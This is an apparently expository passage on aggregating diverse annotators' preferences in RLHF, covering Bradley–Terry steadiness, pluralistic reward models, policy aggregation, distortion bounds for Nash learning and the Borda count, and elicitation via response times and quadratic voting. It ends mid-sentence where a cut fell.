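All these methods start from utilities, but developers usually have only annotators' comparisons between options. They could fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's comparisons and add up the scores, but the scale of each annotator's scores depends on how consistently that annotator chooses.

Let uᵢ be person i's utility and bᵢ a positive number for how steadily that person chooses. The probability that person i picks A over B is

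P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−bᵢ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)))]

The data reveal only the product of bᵢ and the utility gap. A person with a gap of 2 and a steadiness of 1 makes exactly the same choices as a person with a gap of 1 and a steadiness of 2. The fitted score is therefore

rᵢ(A) = bᵢuᵢ(A) + a constant

and adding up scores gives each person's utility a weight of bᵢ. People who choose more steadily count as caring more.

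Suppose the three blue supporters in the group of five each have a steadiness of 2 and the two red supporters each have a steadiness of 4. A blue supporter picks blue over red 80 percent of the time, and a red supporter picks red over blue 98 percent of the time. The score gap is 1.4 for each blue supporter and 4 for each red supporter, so red beats blue by 8 (2 × 4) to 4.2 (3 × 1.4). If all five were equally steady, blue would win. The red supporters need to be only 5 percent steadier than the blue supporters for red to win.

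One defense of this unit draws on Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone. A steadier chooser can be seen as noticing smaller differences. But annotators also choose more steadily when they have more time, more experience or a better command of the language, and few people would say that an annotator's preferences deserve less weight because the annotator was tired.

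Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward across user types, and they prove that only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. This rules out the Nash product and maximin, because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change what those rules choose without changing any comparison. However, their model puts the types' rewards on one scale by assuming that every type follows the same choice formula, with no separate parameter for steadiness. If steadiness varies between types, averaging their rewards equally gives some types' utilities more weight than others.

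Dividing each person's fitted scores by their range cancels bᵢ, provided the person is equally steady in every comparison, but it makes the scores depend again on which options are on the list. If someone never makes an inconsistent choice, larger score gaps always fit their data better, so the size of their scores depends on whatever limit the developer sets.

### RLHF with several parties

To normalise or weight people's rewards, a developer must know who made each judgement. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) keeps this information by dividing annotators into parties, each a person or group with stable preferences. In its example, half the population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Separate rewards for each half can identify the middle answer as a compromise, but pooled comparisons can't because they are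 all ties.

Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward for each party. The rewards are weighted sums of features, and all the parties' weights are combinations of a few shared patterns, so one party's data helps to estimate the others' rewards.
2. Find the range of rewards that is plausible for each party given the limited data.
3. Choose the policy (the rule for how the system responds to each request) with the highest welfare under the least favourable plausible rewards.

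Welfare can take several forms. If v₁ to v_M are the values that a policy gives to M parties, one family of measures is

W = [(v₁ᵃ + v₂ᵃ + … + v_Mᵃ) / M]^(1/a)

Setting a to 1 gives the utilitarian objective, the average. As a approaches 0, W approaches the Nash objective, the M-th root of the product. As a falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the egalitarian objective, the value for the worst-off party. In the example with two halves, all three answers have the same average, so the utilitarian objective ranks them equally. The Nash and egalitarian objectives both rank the middle answer highest.

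The welfare lost through limited data provably shrinks at the same rate under all three objectives, so a developer can choose between them on ethical grounds. Sharing patterns across parties also reduces the data needed. With M parties, d features, r shared patterns and n comparisons per party, the squared error in a party's estimated reward is roughly proportional to (r² + dr²/M)/n, ignoring logarithmic terms. Fitting each party separately gives a squared error of about d/n, which is larger when there are many parties and few patterns.

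In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than separate or pooled reward models did. The pooled models stayed well short of it even with more data, because one reward could not represent three sets of preferences. The researchers built the simulation to fit their assumptions, so it doesn't show how the method would work on real annotators.

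The Nash objective requires positive values, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so comparison data can't determine it, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. Adding it also makes the Nash product sensitive to differences in steadiness between parties. Doubling a party's steadiness doubles its fitted reward but not the constant, so their sum doesn't double.

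If each party gets equal weight, whoever draws the boundaries between parties can also change the result. When the developer treats the blue supporters as one party and the red supporters as another, the utilitarian objective gives red 0.65 and blue 0.5. Counting the same utilities person by person puts blue ahead by 3 to 2.9.

### Ranking policies by volume

Policy aggregation avoids comparing reward scales by going back to rankings, but it ranks whole policies instead of single options. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, start from the fact that rewards inferred from people's behaviour have no common unit. Their alternative works as follows:

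1. Describe each policy by how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. These frequencies define a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides.
2. For each person, calculate the share of the shape's volume that contains policies they like less. This share, between 0 and 1, is the policy's rank for that person.
3. Apply a voting rule to the ranks. The Borda count adds them up, while the max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank is highest.

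Rescaling a person's rewards doesn't change which policies that person prefers, so the ranks stay the same.

For the group of five, the policies are lotteries over blue, red and green, and a policy's rank for a person is the share of all lotteries that the person likes less. Always giving blue has a rank of 1 for the three blue supporters and 0 for the two red supporters, for a Borda total of 3. Always giving red has a rank of 0.3 for the blue supporters and 1 for the red supporters, for a total of 2.9. A lottery with 49 percent blue and 51 percent red has a higher total, 3.92, because its rank is 0.82 for the blue supporters and 0.73 for the red supporters.

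The max-quantile rule chooses a lottery that gives blue 44 percent of the time and red 56 percent, and all five people prefer this lottery to 78 percent of the others. The rule depends only on the lowest rank anyone gives a lottery, so it would choose the same one if there were 300 blue supporters and two red supporters.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the policy at the centre of the shape always has a rank of at least 1/e (about 37 percent) for everyone, however many people there are. No higher guarantee is possible in general, and the worst case arises when each person wants a different action. The best policy for a particular group can rank much higher, and the paper's algorithm finds it by testing higher and lower ranks until it reaches the highest one that everyone can have at once.

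The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Unvisited warehouses could become risky and then have an incident. Each person cared about some of the warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random number. They then rescaled each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well.

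| Rule | Gini index, five people | Gini index, ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In the five-person case, each person cared about a different warehouse. The sum of rewards almost ignored one person, while both volume-based rules treated everyone nearly alike. The Borda count also had the highest geometric mean of rewards in both cases, though its lead in the five-person case was negligible.

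This shows how badly a sum can go wrong when the scales are arbitrary. But the researchers did not test summing rewards after normalising their ranges, which would also have removed the random multipliers, so the results don't show that ranking by volume is better than normalising. If the multipliers had reflected real differences in how much people cared, favouring those with larger penalties could have been justified.

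Volume also depends on how the developer lists the actions. If the developer adds a copy of green to the group of five, the policy of always giving red rises from the 30th to the 51st percentile for the blue supporters, because many more of the possible lotteries now give green often. Red's Borda total rises to 3.53, passing blue's 3. For a language model, most possible policies produce gibberish, so nearly every sensible policy would have a rank close to 1 for everyone. The method also needs a complete model of the environment, and the researchers say it needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions.

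### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines give a general account of what it means for utilities to share a scale. They look for a change that everyone welcomes and that one can make to any social outcome, in larger or smaller amounts. Utilities are comparable in their sense if one unit of this change always adds 1 to everyone's utility. Money can be such a change if each person values an extra dollar the same amount whatever else they have. The change is defined without reference to anyone's preferences, so it can serve as an external unit of measurement.

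Consider two people who will both receive the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. A bold person values the prizes at 0, 0.5 and 1, and a cautious person values them at 0, 0.8 and 1. At least three changes could serve as the unit:

- Move 1 percentage point of probability from $0 to $100. Both people's utilities rise by 0.01, so they already share a unit. Adding them up gives relative utilitarianism.
- Move 1 percentage point of probability from $0 to $50. The bold person gains 0.005 and the cautious person 0.008. Treating these gains as equal gives the bold person's utilities 1.6 times the weight, which produces one of Harsanyi's weighted sums.
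- Raise the probability of every prize except $0 by 1 percent of its current value. Each person's expected utility also rises by 1 percent. Treating equal percentage gains as equal means adding logarithms, which produces the Nash product.

Different units can lead to different decisions. Suppose the alternatives are $50 for certain and a 64 percent chance of $100. Relative utilitarianism scores the certain $50 higher, at 1.3 to 1.28. The weighted sum scores the gamble higher, at 1.66 to 1.6, and so does the Nash product, at 0.41 to 0.4.

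Caradonna and Raines prove that when a group's preferences over gambles are varied enough, every common unit leads to one of these three methods or to a simple mixture of them. They also prove that the sum remains the only rule that meets d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions when everyone's utilities share such a unit. This partly answers Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi, because utilities derived from gambles can share a unit in a varied group, and so can the logarithms of those utilities, but arbitrary transformations such as squares cannot. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that these utilities measure how people feel, so whether adding them up maximises welfare remains open.

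The test for comparability can also show that a familiar scale doesn't measure different people's utilities in a common unit. In one example, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. A standard way of converting each household's loss into dollars ranks one tax as better, but the total loss in a common unit is smaller under the other. The dollar figures fail the test even though they are calculated with the same prices for every household.

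In the group of five, people's utilities have a common unit only because green is an option. Without green, any change that makes blue more likely pleases three people and displeases two, so no change is welcome to everyone. But all five welcome moving probability from green to red. For each unit of probability moved, each blue supporter gains 0.3 and each red supporter gains 0.9. Rescaling the utilities to make these gains equal makes blue win by 10 to 5.2.

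But all five would also welcome moving probability from green to blue and red in equal parts. A blue supporter gains 0.65 from this change and a red supporter gains 0.4, so rescaling makes red win by 6.4 to 4.6. By varying the split between blue and red, a developer can make one unit of a blue supporter's utility worth anything up to three units of a red supporter's. If the change also moves a little probability from blue to red, the rate can exceed three and all five can still welcome the change. Range normalisation corresponds to a 6 to 11 split between blue and red, which nobody would think of without first knowing everyone's utilities.

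Requiring a common unit therefore rules out neither blue nor red. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are available, choosing between them takes further economic or ethical judgement. A developer would need a reason to think that a particular change matters equally to everyone, as List suggests going from hunger to having enough food does. There is no similar reason to think that moving probability from one chatbot answer to another matters equally to everyone.

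## How much welfare is lost when only choices are known

Even after a developer settles on a common scale for utilities, ordinary preference data record only choices. A rule that sees only choices may pick an answer whose average utility is well below that of the best one. Computer scientists measure this shortfall by its worst case, which they call distortion:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility the rule delivers)

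Here "possible" means any utilities that fit people's choices. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 4 means it may deliver only a quarter of the best option's average utility. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006.

Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give a simple case. Half of a population prefers a to b and half prefers b to a, so the rankings give no reason to favour either. Suppose the voting rule picks a. If a's supporters value both options at about 0.5, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0, then the average value of a is about 0.25 and that of b is about 0.75, so picking a yields about a third of the welfare available.

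### The group of five

Distortion is finite only if something limits people's utilities, since otherwise one person's preference could outweigh everyone else's. The usual limit is unit-sum normalisation, which makes each person's utilities add up to 1.

On that scale, blue does worst in the group of five if its three supporters value each colour at a third while the other two people value only red. Red then totals 3 and blue 1. Red does worst if the three blue supporters value only blue and the other two value each colour at a third. Blue then totals 3.67 and red 0.67, a ratio of 5.5.

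Range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, gives a different answer. Blue always totals 3, and red totals between 2 and 5.

| Choice | Distortion, unit-sum | Distortion, range |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3 | 1.67 |
| Red | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Green | No limit | No limit |
| Best lottery | 1.58 (blue 55%, red 45%) | 1.22 (blue 45%, red 55%) |

Blue is the safer choice on one scale and red on the other. A lottery between them is safer than either, because red is a good choice under the utilities that make blue a bad one. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) describes how to use a linear program to find the best lottery for any set of rankings.

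### Why the classical bounds grow with the number of options

Suppose n people rank m options and each person's utilities add up to 1 (the unit-sum scale). The plurality winner is the first choice of at least n/m people. Each of those people values it at 1/m or more, because it is their favourite of m options. Its total utility is therefore at least n/m². No option can have a total utility above n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

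According to Anshelevich and colleagues, no rule that picks a winner without chance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose 80 people rank ten options. Eight options are each ranked first by ten people. No one ranks the other two, X and Y, first, but 40 people rank X second and the other 40 rank Y second.

- If the rule picks one of the eight, its ten supporters may be indifferent between all ten options and everyone else may value it at 0, so it totals 1. Suppose those ten rank X second. Y could then be worth 0.5 to each of the 40 people who rank it second and 0.1 to each of the ten, for a total of 21.
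- If the rule picks X, X may be worth nothing to anybody while Y totals 20.

More options make the bound worse because first choices and each person's one point can both be split among more options.

The Borda count can do arbitrarily badly on this scale. Suppose one person ranks A, B, C, D, another ranks C, B, D, A, and a third ranks D, B, A, C. B is the Condorcet winner and also wins the Borda count, with 6 points against 4 for each of the others. But if each person values their favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, B is worth nothing to anyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, regard such results as a drawback of the framework, because the results favour plurality, which social choice theorists widely disregard, over the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

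Rules that choose by lottery do better. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed one that half the time picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise picks one with probability proportional to its score, where each voter's first choice gets 1 point, their second 1/2, their third 1/3 and so on. Its distortion grows only slightly faster than the square root of m, which *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives as the best achievable rate.

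The worst-case loss grows with the number of options under any lottery. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options, and ten of the options have ten first choices each. A lottery must give at least one of those ten a probability of 10 percent or less. That option's supporters may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 people value every option at 0.01. Its total value is then 10.9, every other option's is 0.9, and the lottery's expected total is at most 1.9. A language model can write far more than 100 answers, so these bounds give a developer almost no guarantee.

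One way to get a better guarantee is to treat people and options as points in space and assume that people prefer closer options. The total distance from people to the chosen option is then at most 5 times the smallest possible total under Copeland's rule, and at most 3 times under the best rule that doesn't use chance, regardless of the number of options. Gölz and colleagues object that this assumption restricts what people can want. If one person is close to both X and Y, then X and Y are close to each other, so anyone else who likes X must also like Y.

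### How inconsistent choices reveal intensity

Gölz and colleagues instead assume that people choose inconsistently. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same steadiness parameter, β. At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3 percent of comparisons. If the gap is only 0.1, they pick the better answer 62 percent of the time.

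The choices of people who hardly care therefore almost cancel out. In the two-option case above, a's supporters would split about evenly between the two options and b's supporters would nearly always pick b, so b would win about 75 percent of comparisons.

The winner in the Pell Grant example also depends on β if the utilities are rescaled so that including the information is worth 1 to low-income students and leaving it out is worth 0.05 to high-income students. At β = 5, high-income students choose the answer without the information only 56 percent of the time, while low-income students choose the answer with it 99 percent of the time. The answer with the information therefore wins 55 percent of all comparisons, although 80 percent of students would rather not see it. Once β exceeds about 10, high-income students choose consistently enough for the answer without the information to win.

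### What a mixed population still hides

The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as utility gaps grow. At β = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability of a choice 12 percentage points above one half, while a gap of 1 raises it by only 49 points. Per unit of utility, the smallest gaps count about 2.5 times as much as the largest.

Averaging choices across people can hide the preferences of a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose about 2.5 percent of people value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and all other answers at 0.01. At β = 5, choices between any two answers then split 50–50. Yet a has an average utility of 0.025, and each of the others has just under 0.01. If each person judges only one pair, the developer can't identify a even with unlimited data, and a guess will rarely be right when there are many answers.

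As the majority's utilities shrink towards zero, the ratio in this example approaches a limit, which is a lower bound on the distortion of every method that gets one comparison per person:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39 percent of the best average utility. The bound is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10.

The guarantee is therefore worse when people choose more consistently. Someone who always picks the better answer reveals only how they rank the answers. When β is low, the curve is almost straight, so win rates closely track average utility. But each choice is then mostly noise, so the developer needs many more choices.

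If each person judges several pairs, a method could look for patterns within one person's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, such as the Borda count or maximal lotteries.

### Nash learning and the Borda count

Nash learning, which trains a model towards a maximal lottery, achieves the lower bound exactly. Write U for average utility. The proof has three steps, shown here for β = 5:

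1. Straight lines above and below the curve limit how far a win rate can stray from utility. If x beats y with probability p, then p − 0.5 is at most 1.25 U(x) − 0.493 U(y).
2. A maximal lottery never loses on average, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option.
3. Putting the lottery in place of x and the best option in place of y gives 1.25 U(lottery) ≥ 0.493 U(best), so the best option is at most 2.53 times as good.

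The Borda winner only has to do well against the answers that annotators happen to compare it with, so it may lose to the best option. In a construction by Gölz and colleagues, almost all comparisons involve an answer b. Answers a and c each win very close to half of their comparisons with b, but c wins slightly more often and so wins the Borda count. At β = 5, a's average utility can be about 3.5 times c's. A direct vote between a and c would narrowly favour a, but the data contain too few comparisons of the two to change the result.

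Gölz and colleagues also prove an upper bound of 6.4 for the Borda count at β = 5. Alipour and Goyal (2026) lower it to 5.07 in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. RLHF with no limit on how far the model can move therefore guarantees between 20 and 29 percent of the best average utility, compared with 39 percent for Nash learning.

The Borda bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between anonymous answers. Another model on the list could be several times more useful to the average user than the top-ranked one. The site also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the choice of pairs affects the ranking.

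### Staying near the starting model

Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so the fair benchmark is the best model that stays equally close. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee against this benchmark, whatever the starting model and however tight the limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

A version of the paper's example with β = 5 shows how this happens:

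| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97 percent of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3 percent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as a or b. The reward model's scores for a and b then depend mainly on how often each beats c. Answer a wins 3.2 percent of its comparisons with c, and b wins 3.6 percent because the few people who want b choose it reliably. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a would win 71 percent of direct comparisons between them.

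This mistake would be harmless if training could change the model freely, because the model would learn to write c. But suppose the starting model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c. A limit on how far training can move the model from this starting point may let it drop a or b completely but not make c common. RLHF then shifts to b, which gives an average utility of 0.03, when a would have given more than six times as much. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, so it shifts to a.

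At β = 10, the same construction can produce a 500-fold loss, while the loss under Nash learning is at most 5-fold. But this requires c to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as the other answers, even though the starting model hardly ever writes it. Collecting comparisons between the starting model's own answers would avoid this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case, so their exponential result is more a reason to check where the comparisons come from than a forecast for ordinary training. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the developer chooses the two answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently.

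### A comparison of voting rules

Alipour and Goyal apply the same idea to full rankings. Each person picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), then picks a second from the remaining options the same way, and so on. In the table, K stands for β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is twice the lower bound above and equals 5.07 at β = 5.

| Rule | Worst-case distortion | Grows with the number of options m? |
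|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | K/2 | No |
| Borda count | At most K, and close to β or more when β is large | No |
| Copeland | At most K, and close to β or more when β is large | No |
| Plurality veto | At least (β ln m)/6 over a wide range of β | Yes |
| Plurality | At least about half of m or e^β, whichever is smaller, minus 1 | Yes, until m reaches about e^β |
| Random dictatorship | Close to m or more when β is large | Yes |

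(Under plurality veto, each option starts with its first-choice votes. People then take turns removing a vote from whichever remaining option they rank lowest, and the last option with a vote wins.)

Plurality does badly because similar options split their support. Suppose 2 percent of people want only option W, and the other 98 percent would be equally happy with any of 99 other options. At β = 5, W gets 1.2 percent of first choices and each of the others gets just under 1 percent. W wins, although any other option would give 49 times as much average utility.

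The results were the opposite in the classical model, where plurality was best among the rules that don't use chance, and Borda and Copeland both had unlimited distortion. The example that counted against Borda and Copeland no longer works when choices are noisy. If three people value everything but their favourite at 0, they rank the rest in random order, so B doesn't come second on every list. A rule's distortion thus depends heavily on how we assume people choose.

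Randomization still has an advantage in the new model. Alipour and Goyal prove that when β is large, any deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β. Maximal lotteries, which are randomized, achieve about 0.5β. It is an open question whether a deterministic rule outside this class can match them.

### One scale and one β for everyone

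These guarantees depend on comparing welfare between people. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 but need not be normalised, so one person may have far more at stake than another, as in the Pell Grant example. But using the same β for everyone means measuring those stakes by how consistently each person chooses, which has the same weakness as adding up annotators' fitted scores.

The guarantee can fail if β differs between people. Suppose half of a population values A at 1 and B at 0 but chooses hurriedly, with a β of 1. The other half values B at 0.2 and A at 0 and chooses very carefully, with a β of 20. B wins 63 percent of comparisons, so Nash learning picks it, although A's average utility is five times as high. A developer who assumed a β of 5 for everyone would have expected this ratio to be at most 2.53.

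Distortion also needs a meaningful zero point, because it is a ratio. If two answers have average utilities of 0.01 and 0.1, choosing the worse one gives a tenth of the best average utility. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility for both answers leaves their choice probabilities unchanged, but the averages become 0.51 and 0.6, so the worse answer now gives 85 percent of the best. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge this limitation of the framework, in which people's choices depend on differences in utility but the evaluation uses ratios.

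### From worst cases to typical losses

The highest ratios occur when very little is at stake. In the example with the 2.5 percent minority, choosing the wrong answer loses only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger losses are possible at a slightly lower ratio. If 42 percent of people value a at 1 and the other answers at 0, and the remaining 58 percent value a at 0 and the other answers at 0.35, choices between any two answers again split about evenly at β = 5. The average value is 0.42 for a and 0.20 for each other answer, so a wrong guess loses about 0.22, or roughly half of a's average value.

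In the classical model, large losses do not require contrived preferences. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, study electorates in which people's values for the options are random, and find that every voting rule has high distortion on average. But real annotators agree with one another much more than random electorates do, so their average losses may be much smaller.

Average utility can also hide who loses. With a β of 20, Nash learning leaves out the Pell Grant information and achieves a fifth of the best average utility. That is above the tenth guaranteed at that β, but the low-income students get nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to groups within the population and looks for a method that protects several overlapping groups at once. Training a separate lottery for every combination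 of groups would be impractical, since ten overlapping groups could create 1,024 learning problems with little data for each. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how much of the loss comes from the effect of particular people or groups on one another.

None of these theorems gives the size of the loss in a deployed model. Measuring it requires knowing people's utilities on a shared scale, which preference datasets don't record. Simulations use made-up utilities instead. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) lists a 2019 study of distortion by Benadè and colleagues that drew utilities from a normal distribution and derived the rankings from them. Shirali and colleagues used real opinions about electric vehicles but had to infer the utilities, so their analysis doesn't measure the loss directly.

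## Asking people how much they care

A developer who needs people's utilities could ask annotators for more than a choice. They can rate answers, choose between gambles, name a price or spend a limited number of votes, and the annotation software can time their decisions. Most of these signals help to show how strongly one person prefers one answer to another. Adding up the results for different people takes a further assumption, which depends on the signal:

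| Signal | What it adds to a single choice | What must be the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or slider | A position on a scale | The value of each step on the scale |
| Full ranking | The order of many answers at once | The gap between neighbouring ranks |
| Choices between gambles | Each gap as a fraction of a larger gap | The size of the larger gap |
| Response time | Faster choices suggest larger gaps | Caution and noise in deciding |
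| Vote budget | Priorities across several questions | Total stakes across those questions |
| Willingness to pay | Each gap in money | The value of a dollar |

### Ratings, rankings and gambles

The simplest way to measure how much people care is to ask them for a score, say from 1 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1, so a developer can't use the scores to weigh one large improvement against several small ones. A slider gives finer numbers but has the same problem. Annotators also use scales differently. If one uses the whole range from 1 to 10 and another stays between 6 and 8, adding up their scores gives the first more influence, whether or not that person cares more.

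A coarser method is to ask people only whether a preference is strong. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much their responses reveal when utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Consider two populations. In the first, people care only about length, and half like long answers while half like short ones. In the second, people care only about formality and are also evenly split. If each person makes one ordinary comparison, both populations split 50–50, whatever the developer asks. But if the developer asks who strongly prefers a long answer to a short one of equal formality, half of the first population says yes and nobody in the second does. Ge and colleagues prove that for almost any threshold of "strong", one such response per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people and a wide enough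 range of questions.

Ge and colleagues also prove that one ordinary comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the earlier proofs that anonymous choices can't reveal average utility, because Ge and colleagues make two assumptions that those proofs do not: the developer can ask about every combination of features, and everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude. Under the second assumption, a person who cares ten times as much about everything counts the same as anyone else. This is another normalisation, and it sets how one person's utility compares with another's before anyone answers a question.

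Full rankings save effort, since ranking ten answers settles 45 comparisons at once. But they don't record how much more a person values one answer than another. The five annotators gave complete rankings, and we still couldn't tell from them whether the blue supporters valued red at 0.9 or at 0.1.

Gambles can show how much someone cares. The developer asks a blue supporter to choose between red for certain and a gamble that gives either blue or green, then adjusts the odds. On a scale where green is 0 and blue is 1, someone who values red at 0.9 takes red when the chance of blue is 50, 75 or 87.5 percent, and takes the gamble when it is 93.75 percent. These four answers place red between 0.875 and 0.94. Four questions are a lot of work for one number, and the number also reflects how cautious the person is. Annotators would also only be imagining the gamble, since they don't have to live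 with the chatbot's answer. Whitfill and Slocum mention such choices only as an idea for future work.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference between the options. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a large literature in psychology for this link and uses response times to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate the average preference of people who disagree.

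They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. A person's impression starts out neutral and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap, v, while random noise pushes it both ways. The person decides when the impression reaches a boundary, b, on either side. The probability of choosing the better option is then

1 / [1 + exp(−2bv)]

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger gap makes choices both more consistent and faster. If one person could repeat the same choice many times, the developer could work out the gap from

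v = b × (share choosing the better option − share choosing the other) / average time

Pooled choices hide the strong preferences of a minority, but response times can reveal them. In an earlier example, two populations made about the same choices. In the divided population, 80 percent of people valued A 1 unit above B and 20 percent valued B 6 units above A. In the uniform population, everyone valued A 0.34 units above B. If b is 0.5, the model predicts that choices of A take about 45 percent longer on average than choices of B in the divided population, because the people who badly want B decide quickly. It predicts no difference in the uniform population.

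Echenique and colleagues turn this into a method that needs only one choice from each anonymous person. They derive a weight for every possible response time and multiply it by +1 or −1, depending on the choice. On average, the result equals that person's utility gap, so the mean across people approaches the average gap as more people respond. The method also estimates the boundary from the same data, mainly from the fastest responses. With enough data, it finds the option with the highest average utility and so removes the distortion that affects every choice-only method.

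This works only if everyone has the same boundary, which the researchers compare to assuming that everyone chooses equally consistently. More cautious annotators wait for more evidence, so they choose more slowly and more consistently, and the method misjudges their utility gaps. The model also assumes that everyone's impressions are equally noisy. An annotator whose impressions were twice as noisy would behave exactly like one with half the utility gap and half the caution. Response times therefore improve on choices alone, but they still measure each person's utility relative to how that person makes decisions.

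To test the method on real people, the researchers used 13,793 decisions in which 98 participants chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They compared the method's estimate with the average of preferences fitted to each participant separately. On a measure where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction, the method reached about 0.998, while a choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and the problem had only two features. The benchmark also came from Bradley–Terry fits, which give more weight to participants who choose more consistently.

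Annotators comparing two long chatbot answers face a different task and may spend most of their time reading rather than deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time spent on anything other than deciding, but they have no data from language-model annotation because standard datasets don't record response times. Developers could record them with little effort and without tracking each annotator's identity.

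### Vote budgets

Quadratic voting makes people pay to express strong preferences. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic rule, under which x votes cost x². Suppose someone gains s if their side wins, and each vote raises its chance of winning by p. Buying x votes gains them spx on average and costs x², so the best number to buy is sp/2. A person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes, so each side's vote total is proportional to the total its supporters have at stake. If each vote cost the same, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford.

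*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, reports a proof by Lalley and Weyl that only the quadratic price makes voting efficient whatever people's values are, provided voters take the effect of a vote as given. But buying votes with money would favour the rich. In the version that Georgescu and colleagues analyse, everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across several questions.

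A fixed budget shows what each person cares about most, but it no longer shows who has more at stake overall. Suppose every student gets 100 credits for two questions, one about the Pell Grant information and one about the chatbot's tone. Low-income students have 20 units at stake on the first and 1 on the second, so they put almost all their credits into the first and cast about 10 votes each for the information. If high-income students have 1 unit at stake on each question, they cast about 7 votes on each. With 20 low-income and 80 high-income students, the information loses 566 to 200. If tone matters five times as much to the high-income students, they have only about 2 votes each left for the first question, and the information wins 200 to 157, even though nobody's stake in it has changed.

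*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) studies a system that gives votes to competing moral theories instead of people. If votes must represent each theory's preferences, then under some simplifying assumptions a fixed budget with quadratic costs produces the same votes as variance normalisation. This makes a vote budget a way to get people to normalise their own preferences, and the result depends on which questions are on the list.

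Fake accounts are another weakness. Ten votes cost 100 credits from one account, but only 10 credits if ten accounts buy one vote each. A developer can verify the accounts of a few hundred hired annotators, but verifying those of a public chatbot's users would be much harder. *Toward Web 4.0* also cites work showing that the rising price can lead better-informed voters to abstain when everyone has the same goal but different information, and can make it easier to pay others for their votes than a constant price would. Georgescu and colleagues note that quadratic voting has few real-life applications so far.

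### Why comparing answers leaves out priorities

Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary comparisons are inadequate even for a single person. A language model answers many requests, and training that improves some answers may make others worse. In one run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), they tracked 100 comparisons held out of the training data. The average training penalty on these comparisons fell, but for 27 percent of them the penalty ended higher than it started.

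In one example, two models each answer three requests. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better wording in the other two answers, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A is far more useful.

The proof is short:

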